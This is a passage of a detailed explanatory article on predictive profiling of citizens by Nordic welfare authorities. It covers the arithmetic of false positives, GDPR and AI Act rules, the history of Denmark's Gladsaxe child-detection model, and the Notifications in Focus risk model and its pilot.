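# Predictive profiling of citizens in the Nordic welfare states: the projects, the disputes and the outcomes

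## What predictive profiling is and why Nordic states could do it

Predictive profiling means using a person's data to estimate a future or hidden fact about them. For example, an authority might estimate whether a newly unemployed welder will still be out of work in a year, whether a child is at risk of neglect, whether an older woman living alone will soon need balance training, or whether a housing benefit payment is too high. Banks and insurers have scored their customers this way for decades. Since the 2000s, public authorities in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland have built models that score citizens using records the welfare state already keeps.

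The authorities wanted profiling either to find people they should offer help to (need prediction) or to choose whose benefit payments to investigate (control models). Regulators, lawyers, journalists and sometimes the developers stopped many of the need-prediction projects, while control models have generally lasted longer.

### From past cases to a flag

Analysts build a profiling model from past cases. For example, a job centre that wants to predict which newly unemployed people will need intensive help can use the records of tens of thousands of people who registered in earlier years. The records show what staff could see about each person on the first day (age, education, last occupation, earlier periods on benefit) and what happened afterwards. The first-day facts are the input variables and the later event is the outcome. A statistical procedure then searches for the combination of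 input variables that best reproduces the known outcomes. This can be a simple logistic regression, which weights each variable and adds up the results, or a more complex method that combines the results of several hundred decision trees.

When a new person registers, the model converts their variables into a score, usually between 0 and 1, which its developers interpret as a probability. Someone at the agency has chosen a threshold, and the model flags everyone who scores above it. A caseworker sees the flag or the score and responds, for example by phoning the person, calling them in for an early interview or opening a file. The threshold determines how many people the agency contacts unnecessarily and how many it overlooks.

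The outcome a model is meant to predict is often hard to measure. No register records whether a child suffered neglect. Municipalities do record reports of concern, investigations and foster care placements, so developers train the model to predict one of these events as a proxy for neglect. The scores therefore estimate how likely the authority is to step in, not how likely the child is to come to harm. If caseworkers used to look harder at single mothers or immigrant families, the model will repeat that bias by giving those families higher risk scores. Benefit control has a similar problem, because an agency knows that a payment was wrong only if someone checked it. Long-term unemployment is easier to measure because the benefit register shows how long each person drew benefit, although that also depends on the help the person got.

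### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

In an invented example, a municipality has 10,000 children, and 4% of them, or 400, will have the outcome that a model is meant to predict. The model correctly flags 80% of these 400 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,600.

| Invented example | With the outcome | Without the outcome | All children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 960 | 1,280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,640 | 8,720 |
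| All children | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The model flags 1,280 children, of whom 320 (25%) are true cases. The other 960 are false positives, children who do not have the problem the model is meant to detect. The model misses another 80 children who do have it.

Whether this is a good model depends on the comparison. A flagged child is about six times as likely to be a true case as a child picked at random (25% against 4%), and fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged children are true cases. However, three out of four flagged children are not true cases. All three figures are correct, but developers tend to quote the first two and opponents the third.

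The share of correct flags is low more because the outcome is rare than because of any defect in the model. If *p* is the share of people with the outcome, *s* the share of them that the model finds and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *s* and *f* stayed the same but only 1% of the children had the outcome, the model would flag 1,070 children, and 80 of those flags, or 7.5%, would be correct. Overall accuracy, the figure that press releases favour, is of little use here. The model in the example classifies 89.6% of the children correctly, but a rule that never flagged anybody would classify 96% correctly and find none of the children with the outcome.

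Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the municipality sets a stricter threshold and flags only half of the 400 true cases, along with 3% of the other children. It then flags 488 children, of whom 41% are true cases, but misses 200 true cases instead of 80.

The consequences of a false positive depend on what the caseworker does next. Under need prediction, the 960 families get an offer they do not need. They can decline it in principle, but it may not feel optional when it comes from the office that can also remove children. Under a control model, 960 people have to account for their income, their rent or who sleeps at their address, and some may wait for money while they do. People flagged correctly get help under need prediction and a demand for repayment under a control model.

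Most of the Nordic models are decision support, meaning that a caseworker sees the output before deciding. In a fully automated decision, nobody looks at the case before the result takes effect. Nordic agencies have long automated routine decisions, but typically by applying fixed rules to known facts, such as paying child benefit once a birth is registered, which involves no prediction. The distinction between decision support and automated decisions is less clear in practice, because a caseworker with forty cases a day may follow the model's score every time. Much of the legal argument is about this situation.

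### Registers, municipalities and trust

Sweden gave its residents personal identity numbers in 1947, and Denmark, Norway and Finland followed in the 1960s. Tax offices, hospitals, schools and job centres file a person's records under the same number, so an analyst can link them without having to match names. By 1981 Denmark's registers were complete enough for its statistical office to conduct a census from them alone. Developers of profiling models in these countries therefore start with data that would take years to assemble elsewhere.

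Universal benefits and services such as child benefit, state pensions, public health care and visits by health nurses reach the great majority of people, so the registers hold detailed records on the well-off as well as the poor. In states that help only the poor, the data and the models built on them mostly cover the poor. Under Nordic social law, authorities are also expected to seek out people in need, not merely wait for applications. Officials with this duty and full registers have an obvious reason to want a model that ranks residents by likely need.

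Self-governing municipalities, 98 in Denmark and 290 in Sweden, do much of the work. They run child protection and elder care, and in Denmark also the job centres. (Finland moved social and health services from its municipalities to larger counties in 2023.) Each municipality has its own budget, politicians, software contracts and lawyers, so one could try out a model while its neighbour did nothing. The legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen, in *AI i den offentlige sektor* ("AI in the public sector"), describe Danish municipalities that read the same provisions differently and disagreed about whether the same kind of project was lawful.

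Trust is also high in the Nordic countries, but not evenly spread. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports a survey that most countries conducted in autumn 2025. People rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10, and the table shows the share who answered 6 or more.

| Trust in 2025 (OECD) | Denmark | Sweden | Norway | Finland | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 73% | 69% | 78% | 89% | 63% |
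| Courts and judicial system | 77% | 65% | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Local government | 48% | 46% | 48% | 62% | 46% |
| National civil service | 43% | 41% | 50% | 69% | 46% |
| National government | 44% | 42% | 57% | 50% | 40% |

The Nordic countries clearly lead on trust in the police and courts, but their lead is much smaller for the bodies that do the profiling. Danes and Swedes trust the civil service slightly less than the OECD average, and only in Finland is trust in local government far above it. The Finnish figures call for some caution because Statistics Finland ran the survey there, while private firms ran it in the other three countries, and people may answer a national statistical office differently. Most countries also used quota samples, which are weaker than random ones.

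Other questions in the same survey relate more closely to profiling. In Finland, 79% of people think it likely that public agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, against 52% across OECD member countries, according to the OECD's *Trust in government*. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* reports that 75% of people in Finland expect fair treatment when applying for a benefit, against an average of 53%. Both expectations are associated with trust in the civil service after controlling for other factors, and a profiling scandal in a benefit office would affect both.

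A differently worded question reverses the ranking. For *Trust in Society* (2026), the polling firm Verian asked about 1,000 people in each country in spring 2026 how strong trust was in their country, again from 0 to 10. Danes gave 6.53 on average, Swedes 6.09, Norwegians 5.86 and Finns 5.41. The share who thought that social trust had weakened over the past few years ranged from 65% in Denmark to 79% in Finland. Only 8% of Finns said that municipalities and their decision-makers increase trust, although 62% of Finns in the OECD survey expressed trust in local government. The OECD survey measures people's own trust in a named body, while Verian's measures their impression of the national mood. Neither shows that people accept profiling, which researchers have asked about separately.

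The last condition hinders the authorities as much as it helps them. Sweden has had a statutory right of access to official documents since 1766, Finland inherited the tradition, and Denmark and Norway passed access laws in 1970. Exceptions protect personal files and, often, methods of control. Contracts, project plans, internal evaluations and correspondence with regulators are often open to anyone who asks, and people can separately demand the data that an authority holds on them. The drafters of a 2019 Danish bill on workplace inspections, which Küçüksu and Olsen quote, relied on this. They reasoned that even if nobody could say in advance which criteria machine learning would produce, the authority could always tell anyone who requested access which data it had used.

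### The data protection rules

Most of the Nordic disputes concern a few articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. Norway is outside the EU but follows the regulation through the European Economic Area agreement. The GDPR defines profiling broadly, as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation or behaviour. This covers simple points systems as well as neural networks.

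Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an authority may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, unless a law permits it. Profiling models usually depend on reuse. A clinic records a missed appointment to run its services, and the record becomes a risk factor only when somebody joins it to other files, as the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to do with a points scheme for finding vulnerable children. Data minimisation, also in Article 5, limits an authority to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This is difficult to apply to profiling because developers often cannot tell which variables are necessary until they have tried many.

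Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, a rule in law that allows an authority to process the data for a given purpose (*hjemmel* in Danish and Norwegian). Public authorities mostly rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority. Article 6(3) requires this basis to be in EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim. Article 9 generally prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories. Under Article 9(2)(g), an authority may use such data for a substantial public interest only if a proportionate law provides for it with specific safeguards. Authorities can seldom rely on consent instead, because people who depend on them are hardly free to refuse.

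In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about the bulk collection of communications data, the EU Court of Justice held that a law permitting such a measure must set clear and precise rules on its scope, and that the need for safeguards is greater when the processing is automated. The Court later applied this standard to a more ordinary case, a Latvian tax authority's request for data from a website with car advertisements. But as Küçüksu and Olsen point out, it has never ruled on whether a law that lets a caseworker read a file also lets a computer score it.

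The Danish Data Protection Agency has in effect said that a general duty in social law to help certain people is not enough to permit the use of AI, and that the legislature has to provide for it more explicitly. The agency regards AI as an especially intrusive way of processing personal data, because it can find connections and draw conclusions far beyond what a human caseworker could. Küçüksu and Olsen object that AI is not always more intrusive than a person with the same documents, and that the agency should have examined what the particular system did rather than reasoning about AI in the abstract. They add that authorities still cannot tell whether a law must name the system, the type of decision, or merely AI.

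The objection is strong against a rule on all "AI", since the word covers tools that sort mail as well as tools that rank families. It is weaker against a rule on need prediction. A caseworker normally opens a person's file because that person has applied for help or someone has reported them. A need-prediction model may search the files of everyone in a municipality to pick out a few hundred people who have neither applied nor been reported, and it is hard to find a basis for that in a statute that lawmakers wrote for individual cases.

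Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person consents, a contract requires them or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The preamble adds that such measures should not concern a child. For years authorities assumed that this article did not cover decision support, because a human made the final decision. The *Schufa* judgment of December 2023 made that assumption doubtful. Schufa is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the figure to banks. It argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

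In a welfare office, the judgment means that a caseworker's signature does not by itself exempt a model from Article 22. Küçüksu and Olsen consider the case relevant to public authorities, although it concerned a private company, because the GDPR binds both. They also note that nobody knows where the line runs. It is unclear, for example, whether a flag is decisive if caseworkers follow it in nine cases out of ten, or in six. The answer may also depend on what follows from the flag. An offer of balance training is hardly a significant effect within the meaning of the article, the loss of a benefit clearly is, and selection for an investigation lies somewhere between. In a later credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court added that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

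In Denmark the argument has been about the legal basis for decision support under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR, while lawmakers in Norway and Finland concentrated on full automation under Article 22.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk, applies alongside the GDPR. It came too late to affect most of the early Nordic disputes. The Act exempts software that only applies rules written by people, so a points table that officials drew up by hand may fall under the GDPR alone.

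Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Because the ban requires a detriment, a model used to offer help is in a better legal position than one used to start investigations, even when both draw on the same registers.

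Besides the banned systems, the Act defines a class of high-risk systems, which authorities may use if they meet certain duties. Annex III lists these systems. They include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim these. The annex's employment entry covers recruitment and the management of workers, so a job centre's profiling of its clients fits better under public services. Makers can have a listed system exempted from the high-risk class by showing that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

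Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

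If an authority lawfully takes a system into use before the new date, the duties do not apply until someone significantly changes the system's design. Under the 2024 text, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

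## The Gladsaxe model, 2017 to 2019

Gladsaxe is a fairly prosperous municipality of about 70,000 people just outside Copenhagen. In 2017 its council backed one of the first Danish attempts to predict which children would need help. Officials called the project "data-supported early detection", but the press and the public came to call it the Gladsaxe model. Kristensen (2022) reconstructed its history in *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), using the municipality's papers and 13 interviews with its politicians, directors and staff. The account is detailed on events inside the town hall, but Kristensen interviewed no parents or outside critics.

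The idea came from a review of old cases in spring 2016. The family department found that it often identified children in difficulty only when they were 8 to 12 years old, although other departments had noticed signs of trouble years before. Danish child protection services mostly learn about a child through a notification, which is a report of concern from someone such as a teacher, doctor or neighbour, and usually describes symptoms in the child, such as absence from school. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder quote the head of child protection on what these reports left out. The employment service was the first to know when a long-term unemployed woman became pregnant, but it had no "forward information-button" for telling child protection.

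### The planned model

The municipality wanted to combine the files that its departments kept separately. *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023) lists the kinds of data the municipality had in mind: parents' employment histories, housing, substance abuse, disability, dental care, health, special-needs education, daycare and earlier contact with child protection. By November 2018 the project group had 44 possible risk indicators from nine data sources. According to Kristensen, staff had picked them from the research literature, a review of ten case files and the advice of colleagues who worked with families. The signs they considered included missed appointments with the dentist or the health nurse and earlier notifications about the child.

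Analysts would then train a model on the records of every child in Gladsaxe aged 0 to 6, divided into a group of vulnerable children and a control group. They planned to use placement outside the home as the proxy for neglect. They chose a decision tree, which divides the children in the training data into smaller and smaller groups, one variable at a time. It might first split them by whether their parents had been unemployed for more than a year, and then by whether they had missed dental appointments. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 children had both features and the authorities had placed 30 of them in care. The model would then give a risk of 15% to any new child with both. The developers liked this method because staff could follow the path that led to each percentage.

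The project was meant to find combinations of indicators. The project manager told Ratner and Elmholdt that professionals seldom have reason to act on a single indicator. But if a child had missed the dentist, the parents were long-term unemployed and one more indicator was present, the manager said, that would be reason enough to contact the family and ask whether it wanted help.

It is doubtful whether Gladsaxe had enough data for this. A municipality of its size has roughly 5,000 children under seven. According to Ratner and Schrøder, Danish authorities place about 4% of children outside the home at some point during childhood. At that rate, about 200 of the 5,000 would be placed, many of them only after the age of six. With so few cases, a decision tree that can choose among 44 indicators will easily fit chance patterns. Older age groups would have added more cases, but Kristensen reports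 problems with access to data, their quality and how far back they went.

A flag from the model would not have started a child protection case by itself. A member of staff would first have looked at the data and either deleted the record or asked the family for consent to go further. If the family refused, the municipality would have deleted the record. Any help offered would have been voluntary.

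### "Only the computer"

The municipality responded to privacy worries mainly by saying that no human being would see everyone's data. A manager told Ratner and Schrøder that all the records would lie in "a black box which neither I nor other employees could access". The algorithm would bring only a small share of children to a caseworker's attention. A municipal presentation from 2018 illustrated this with a drawing of a "statistical black hole", into which the data disappeared and from which a few names came out. The officials considered this more ethical than having caseworkers read the whole population's files.

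Ratner and Schrøder point out that the defence treats surveillance as something only humans do, so that a computer may compare a family's records without anyone having watched the family. There is some sense in this, since many people would mind a neighbour who works at the town hall reading about their treatment for alcoholism more than they would mind a program counting it. But data protection law covers automated processing whether or not anyone reads the result, and analysts would have had to handle the records to build and check the model. The defence also does not apply to the families the model flags, because a caseworker does see their details.

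Existing rules required the municipality to get families' consent before merging data from different welfare departments. Under the plan, it would merge the data and score families first, then ask only the flagged families for consent, which required an exemption from the law. Asking everyone beforehand would have defeated the purpose, because the parents most likely to refuse might include those the municipality most wanted to find.

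### The request for an exemption

Denmark then had a scheme that let selected "free municipalities" ask ministries to exempt them from national rules so they could try simpler ways of working. The government admitted Gladsaxe to the scheme in October 2016. In spring 2017 a working group looked at the law and the available data and sounded out the interior ministry. In September the council approved the application for an exemption by 24 votes to 1.

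The councillors Kristensen interviewed said they had focused on the project's purpose and had not fully understood what the new methods involved. The chair of the children's committee said afterwards that someone needed to explain to politicians, including the chair, what artificial intelligence is and does. The mayor would have liked the council to be involved earlier, to discuss the political side of the project rather than the technical one.

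In December 2017 the ministry refused the exemption, although it liked the idea. It preferred to change the law for all municipalities, and told Gladsaxe that it would try to do so in connection with a data protection bill then before parliament. Kristensen places the refusal before the outcry in the press, as do Ratner and Schrøder, but Ratner and Elmholdt place it after. A data scientist on the project told Ratner and Schrøder it was surprising that the ministry would not let one municipality test the model before giving every municipality permission to use it.

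The refusal did more damage than it seemed to at the time, because a trial in one municipality could have shown whether the model identified the right children and how families reacted to being contacted. Instead, the untested idea became national policy, and ministers rather than local officials chose the setting in which the public first heard about it.

### The "ghetto" plan

The setting was the government's programme against "parallel societies", *Ét Danmark uden parallelsamfund* ("One Denmark without parallel societies"), published on 1 March 2018. It dealt with deprived housing estates that the state officially called ghettos, and with the immigrants and their descendants who lived there. The government promised in the subtitle that no ghettos would be left by 2030.

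Its proposals included a right for municipalities to merge data for the early detection of vulnerable children. A text box named Gladsaxe as the inspiration and described its application, which covered data from the health, social, employment and daycare departments and used indicators such as missed dental appointments, the number of notifications about a child, parents' treatment for substance abuse and their contact with the job centre. The proposal would give all municipalities the same opportunity.

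Gladsaxe had wanted to offer help to any family with young children in the municipality, but the government gave the idea a different purpose. Its plan referred to vulnerable children in parallel societies, violence and "honour-related" conflicts, and parents from countries where violence is a lawful part of raising children. The surrounding proposals were mostly coercive. Parents on the listed estates would have to send their children to daycare for at least 30 hours a week from the age of one or lose child benefit, and professionals who failed to report a child at risk could go to prison for up to four months, or a year in aggravated cases. Readers of the plan had little reason to see the Gladsaxe model as an offer of help. Ratner and Schrøder call the result a "racialised" version of the algorithm and consider it the cause of the massive media attention that followed.

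The news agency Ritzau reported on 27 February that municipalities were to use data to find vulnerable children, and the newspapers reacted within days. On 3 March the daily *Politiken* ran the headline that the government wanted to monitor all families with children and hand out points. *Information* wrote on 7 March that a municipality that wanted to help children was being accused of turning Denmark into East Germany. On 15 March an editorial in *Berlingske* argued that good intentions led straight to the surveillance society. Others brought up China and George Orwell's *1984*.

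### The reported points

The points are the detail of the Gladsaxe model that people remember. Eticas Foundation's *'Gladsaxe' in Denmark monitoring vulnerable children*, a web page by a group that audits algorithms, lists 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. It also quotes one of the jokes Danes made about the system, which began "Oh no, I forgot the dentist".

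A single mother who has depression and no job, and who has missed one doctor's appointment and one dental appointment, scores 3,000 + 500 + 1,000 + 300 = 4,800. The illness accounts for almost two thirds of her score, and it counts six times as much as unemployment and ten times as much as a missed dental appointment. Without the diagnosis, she would score 1,800. A parent with a diagnosis who has a job and keeps every appointment scores 3,000, although nothing suggests that this parent's child is worse off.

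The effect of such a score depends on the threshold, and the available figures do not include one. If it were 3,000, the municipality would contact every family in which a parent had a recorded mental illness, whatever else was true of them. If it were 4,500, it would contact the single mother, but not if she found a job, which would lower her score to 4,300 even if everything at home stayed the same. The large numbers also look more exact than they are, since scores of 30, 10, 5 and 3 would rank families in the same order. Above all, the sum gives a missed dental appointment the same weight in every family, whereas a decision tree is meant to let that weight depend on what else is known.

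Eticas took the figures from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that published them in 2019. The Danish source is most likely Jakob Sorgenfri Kjær's *Politiken* article of 3 March 2018. Of the press reports that Kristensen lists, it is the earliest with "points" in its headline. Kristensen and both pairs of researchers worked with internal documents from Gladsaxe, but none of them reproduces the four weights. Kristensen calls the points system a misunderstanding that later articles and reports repeated. The municipality also denied at the time that it was a points system, in a statement carried by the news site Altinget on 8 March 2018.

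Both versions may be partly true. The director for children and culture told Kristensen that the model had changed during development and had not been ready to make public. An early sketch may well have used points that the analysts later dropped. In that case the denial was accurate about the 2018 decision tree, but not necessarily about everything that circulated in 2017. The figures are best read as a reported illustration, not as the rules of a working system.

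### How far the work got

Gladsaxe never had a working system. Analysts continued with the model from January to November 2018, after the press storm, because neither the council nor the government had told them to stop. Kristensen reports that they finished neither the data model nor the procedure for handling its results, and Ratner and Schrøder write that the project ended before the municipality could fully develop the algorithm or put it into use. Minutes from November 2018, which Ratner and Elmholdt quote, use the present tense to describe obtaining data on vulnerable children, a control group and parents, so the preparations may have gone beyond planning. None of the three studies reports that the model scored or flagged any family.

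Accounts in English often misdescribe the Gladsaxe model. It was never put into use, and its data would have come from the municipality's own departments. Privacy International's *Danish central agency expands algorithmic administration* nevertheless states that Gladsaxe had begun identifying children at risk by 2018, with information from Udbetaling Danmark, the national agency that pays out benefits and runs the models used in Danish benefit control. The model would have estimated the likelihood of placement in care as a proxy for risk, and the planned response was a phone call and an offer of help. According to Eticas, however, the government planned to take vulnerable children into custody before a crisis occurred.

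Gladsaxe also used some of the same indicators to monitor neighbourhoods. An undated presentation by the municipality describes a pilot project that tracked school absence, exam marks, missed dental appointments and unemployment by neighbourhood. Managers used the figures to notice when a housing area was doing worse than the rest. The uproar came when officials proposed linking missed dental appointments to named children.

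### The case for the model and the case against it

The officials argued first that the existing system found some children too late. They pointed out that the first three years matter most for a child's development, and the municipality's 2016 strategy referred to the economist James Heckman, whose work estimates a very high return on early investment in children. They also argued that a municipality bears some responsibility for what happens next if it holds information that could reveal a child in trouble and does not use it. The then chief executive called this "the double ethics", meaning that using citizens' data and leaving them unused both raise ethical questions. One director made a similar point to Ratner and Elmholdt.

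Supporters of the model could also point to practical experience. Four staff members were already contacting parents in the same situation as those the model was meant to find, and had taken several hundred families through short, intensive courses of support without opening a formal case. According to the director for children and culture, nobody declined and everyone was grateful. An outside evaluation of another of the municipality's family programmes, from 2016 to 2019, also showed very good results. This makes it credible that Gladsaxe could have helped the families the model found, but it does not show that parents would have been as welcoming if a computer's calculation had prompted the contact. The experience also weakens the case for the model somewhat, since staff had evidently found several hundred families without it.

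Most critics accepted earlier help but objected to the method, in which the authorities would examine every family with small children to find a few. They also feared misuse of the data and doubted that parents would be able to find out why the municipality had singled them out. One Gladsaxe councillor told Kristensen about a more practical danger. If health nurses, who are supposed to help families, also register data about them, some parents may turn down the visits for fear of ending up in a category. The model could then have driven away the families it was meant to reach, and the municipality would have lost a source of information that already worked.

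Ratner and Elmholdt also object on principle that the Gladsaxe model would have made a parent's unemployment or illness grounds for contact before anyone was worried about the child, and so treated every parent as a possible risk. Drawing on the social work scholar Eileen Munro, they warn that good interventions sometimes end badly, and that describing child protection as a matter of risk makes each bad outcome look like a failure of management.

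Not all outsiders opposed the model. Lisbeth Zornig Andersen, a former chair of Denmark's National Council for Children, argued in the press that municipalities should go even further in their use of data.

Nobody published an estimate of how many families the model would flag or how many of those flags would be right, so neither side could say how well it would have worked. Placement in care is rare enough that most flagged families would probably have been false positives. Whether that is acceptable depends on how families experience an unnecessary call from the child protection service, and Gladsaxe had not asked them. Kristensen found that the project group brought in professional organisations late and did not involve residents.

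Several of the people Kristensen interviewed blamed the word "algorithm" itself. One director said it sent shivers down politicians' spines. Kristensen connects this with "algorithm aversion", the finding that people trust a human forecast over an algorithm's even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. That probably played some part, but a limited one, because the experiments concern whose prediction people prefer, while the Danish critics mainly objected to merging everyone's records without consent. A more accurate model would not have resolved that objection.

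### The stolen computer and the pause

Political support for the project lasted longer than the headlines suggest. The council discussed the criticism at a seminar in March 2018, where some members were worried but none proposed stopping the project. In May parliament passed the data protection act without the provision that Gladsaxe had hoped for. Hopes rose again in June with a law on "holistic plans" and an open committee hearing at which Mai Mercado, the minister for children and social affairs, spoke in favour of the project. Ministry officials visited Gladsaxe in August to discuss how the municipality might carry out at least parts of the project. By the autumn, however, the administration was giving priority to the family programmes that needed no algorithm.

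On 3 December 2018 thieves took four computers from Gladsaxe town hall. One of them held a spreadsheet with confidential information, including about 20,000 personal identity numbers, equal to more than a quarter of the municipality's population. The municipality reported the loss to the Danish Data Protection Agency and informed those affected. Gladsaxe had asked residents to trust a computer with their records for the detection project. The spreadsheet had no direct connection with that project, but newspapers linked the two at once.

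*Politiken* reported the loss on 12 December. Two days later Christina Egelund of Liberal Alliance, one of the parties in government, withdrew the party's support for the project, and the newspaper reported that the government had shelved its plan to monitor families. Ratner and Schrøder write more generally that several parties abandoned the profiling proposal. In Kristensen's account, the parliamentary majority disappeared with the December withdrawal. In January 2019 the steering group in Gladsaxe put the project on hold, and it never resumed.

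The theft determined when the project ended, but it was probably not the underlying cause. By then the project had gone a year without the exemption it needed, two laws had passed without providing a clear legal basis, and the administration had turned its attention elsewhere. Work might otherwise have continued for some months in the hope of new legislation, but after the theft no politician had anything to gain from proposing it. The municipality commissioned the consultancy PwC to review its information security and in April 2019 set aside money for seven more full-time posts in that area.

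The dispute continued after the project ended. On Christmas Day 2018, *Foreign Policy* published "The Welfare State Is Committing Suicide by Artificial Intelligence". When Ratner and Schrøder searched a Danish press archive for articles that mentioned both children and algorithms, they found none from before 2018 and a rising number afterwards, most of them critical and focused on Gladsaxe. "The Gladsaxe model" became a common expression, and a hashtag, for what can go wrong when authorities make predictions about citizens. Other developers of child-protection models, among them the researchers behind Notifications in Focus, soon had to explain how their projects differed from it.

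## Child-protection models after Gladsaxe, 2018 to 2024

Danish municipalities received 97,288 notifications about children in 2015 and 138,099 in 2021, an increase of 42%, almost all of which came before 2020. Lawmakers had widened the duty to report concerns from 2011 onwards. By 2019 the notifications concerned some 79,000 children, about one in fifteen children in the country.

A caseworker has to judge within 24 hours of receiving a notification whether the child is in danger and needs acute help. If not, the municipality still has to find out whether the child needs support. Some notifications contain only a few facts, while others come with long files, and the municipality's other information about the family is spread across several IT systems. Municipalities also sort notifications in different ways. According to *Aarhus Kommune risikovurdering af underretninger*, a project description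 from KL, the association of Danish municipalities, Aarhus and several others label them red, yellow or green, and a red one requires action within 24 hours.

Gladsaxe had wanted to find children whom nobody had reported, while three other Danish projects dealt with notifications that had already arrived. In one, a research team built a model to score the risk to each reported child. In the other two, municipalities built tools to pick out notifications in their inboxes. Ratner and Schrøder, who studied all four projects, found that none went into full use.

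### How the first Notifications in Focus model worked

Notifications in Focus, which some studies call Decision Support or RISK, began in 2017. VIA University College and TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, a child research centre at Aarhus University, ran it with money from the foundation TrygFonden. They took inspiration from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The Danish team wanted to give caseworkers a score based on data they could already access, and to study whether the score helped them. Unlike Gladsaxe, the team did not plan to combine records from different departments.

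The details of the first model come mainly from Poul Schmith's *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol af Beslutningsstøtten* (2021), a legal review by the law firm that acts as the Danish state's attorney, and from an audit by Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), *Failing Our Youngest*. The team trained the model on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. It counted a child as maltreated if at least one of three things happened within 180 days of the notification:

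- The authorities placed the child outside the home.
- The municipality received a severe notification, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse of the child, a crime by the child or a parent's substance abuse.
- The municipality started a serious preventive measure under section 52 of the Social Services Act, which covers support to families and children.

The team started with about 300 variables on the notification, the child, the parents and the household. It tried a decision tree, a random forest (the average of many trees) and post-Lasso. All three performed about equally well, and the team chose post-Lasso because it was the easiest to understand. The method first ran a regression with a penalty for each variable used, which removed the weak ones. An ordinary regression then set the weights of the nine that remained.

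The raw score is 0.1175 plus the sum of *w*(*x* − *m*)/*s* over the nine inputs. Here *x* is the child's value on an input, *m* and *s* are that input's mean and standard deviation in the data, and *w* is its weight. Dividing *w* by *s* gives the effect on the raw score of one more unit of an input, which makes the inputs easier to compare.

| Input | Weight *w* | Change in raw score per unit |
|---|---|---|
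| Child's age in years | 0.0541 | +0.011 |
| Earlier notifications, past 90 days | 0.0122 | +0.012 |
| Earlier notifications, past 180 days | 0.0472 | +0.033 |
| Notification about a crime by the child | 0.0068 | +0.060 |
| Notification about physical or sexual abuse | 0.0212 | +0.148 |
| Notification about a parent's substance abuse | 0.0245 | +0.102 |
| Preventive measures, past 180 days | 0.0116 | +0.065 |
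| Placements outside the home, past year | −0.0002 | −0.001 |
| Placements outside the home, past five years | 0.0094 | +0.028 |

A newborn with zeros on every input has a raw score of −0.035. For a six-year-old with no history who is reported because a parent abuses alcohol or drugs, age adds 0.067 and the type of notification adds 0.102, giving a raw score of 0.134.

Caseworkers saw this figure only as a score from 1 to 10, on a scale from green to red. The team divided the raw scores into ten equally large groups, so that everything up to 0.009 became a 1, the six-year-old's 0.134 became a 7, and everything above 0.237 became a 10. A 10 meant that the child was in the highest-scoring tenth of reported children. It did not mean that maltreatment was near certain, since a raw score of 0.24 corresponds to roughly a 24% chance of one of the three outcomes.

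The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A version of the model from shortly before the pilot scored 74.9%.

### The pilot in Silkeborg and Hjørring

From November 2018 to February 2019 the team tried the model on 208 notifications in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring. *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (2022) reports that 13 social workers gave each child a risk score, saw the model's score, and then scored the child again. They did this only after finishing the case, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Baggrund for juridiske analyser* (2022), a background note on the project's legal reviews. The model therefore had no influence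 on any family.

The social workers changed their score in 21% of the cases. One raised the score of a 16-year-old who had been reported for a crime from 4 to 8 after the model gave a 10. Under the formula, any 16-year-old reported for a crime scores at least 9, so the model's score added little to the child's age and the reason for the notification, which were already in the file. Another social worker gave a two-year-old a 9 on suspicion of neglect and kept it after the model gave a 1. Suspected neglect was not one of the three notification types in the formula, and a two-year-old scores 1 only if every input other than age is zero.

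Some of the disagreement between the social workers and the model came from the scale. About half of the social workers' scores were 5, 6 or 7, whereas the team had built the model's scale so that each number would occur equally often. A caseworker who gave a 7 where the model gave a 9 may have ranked the child the same as the model did, relative to other children.

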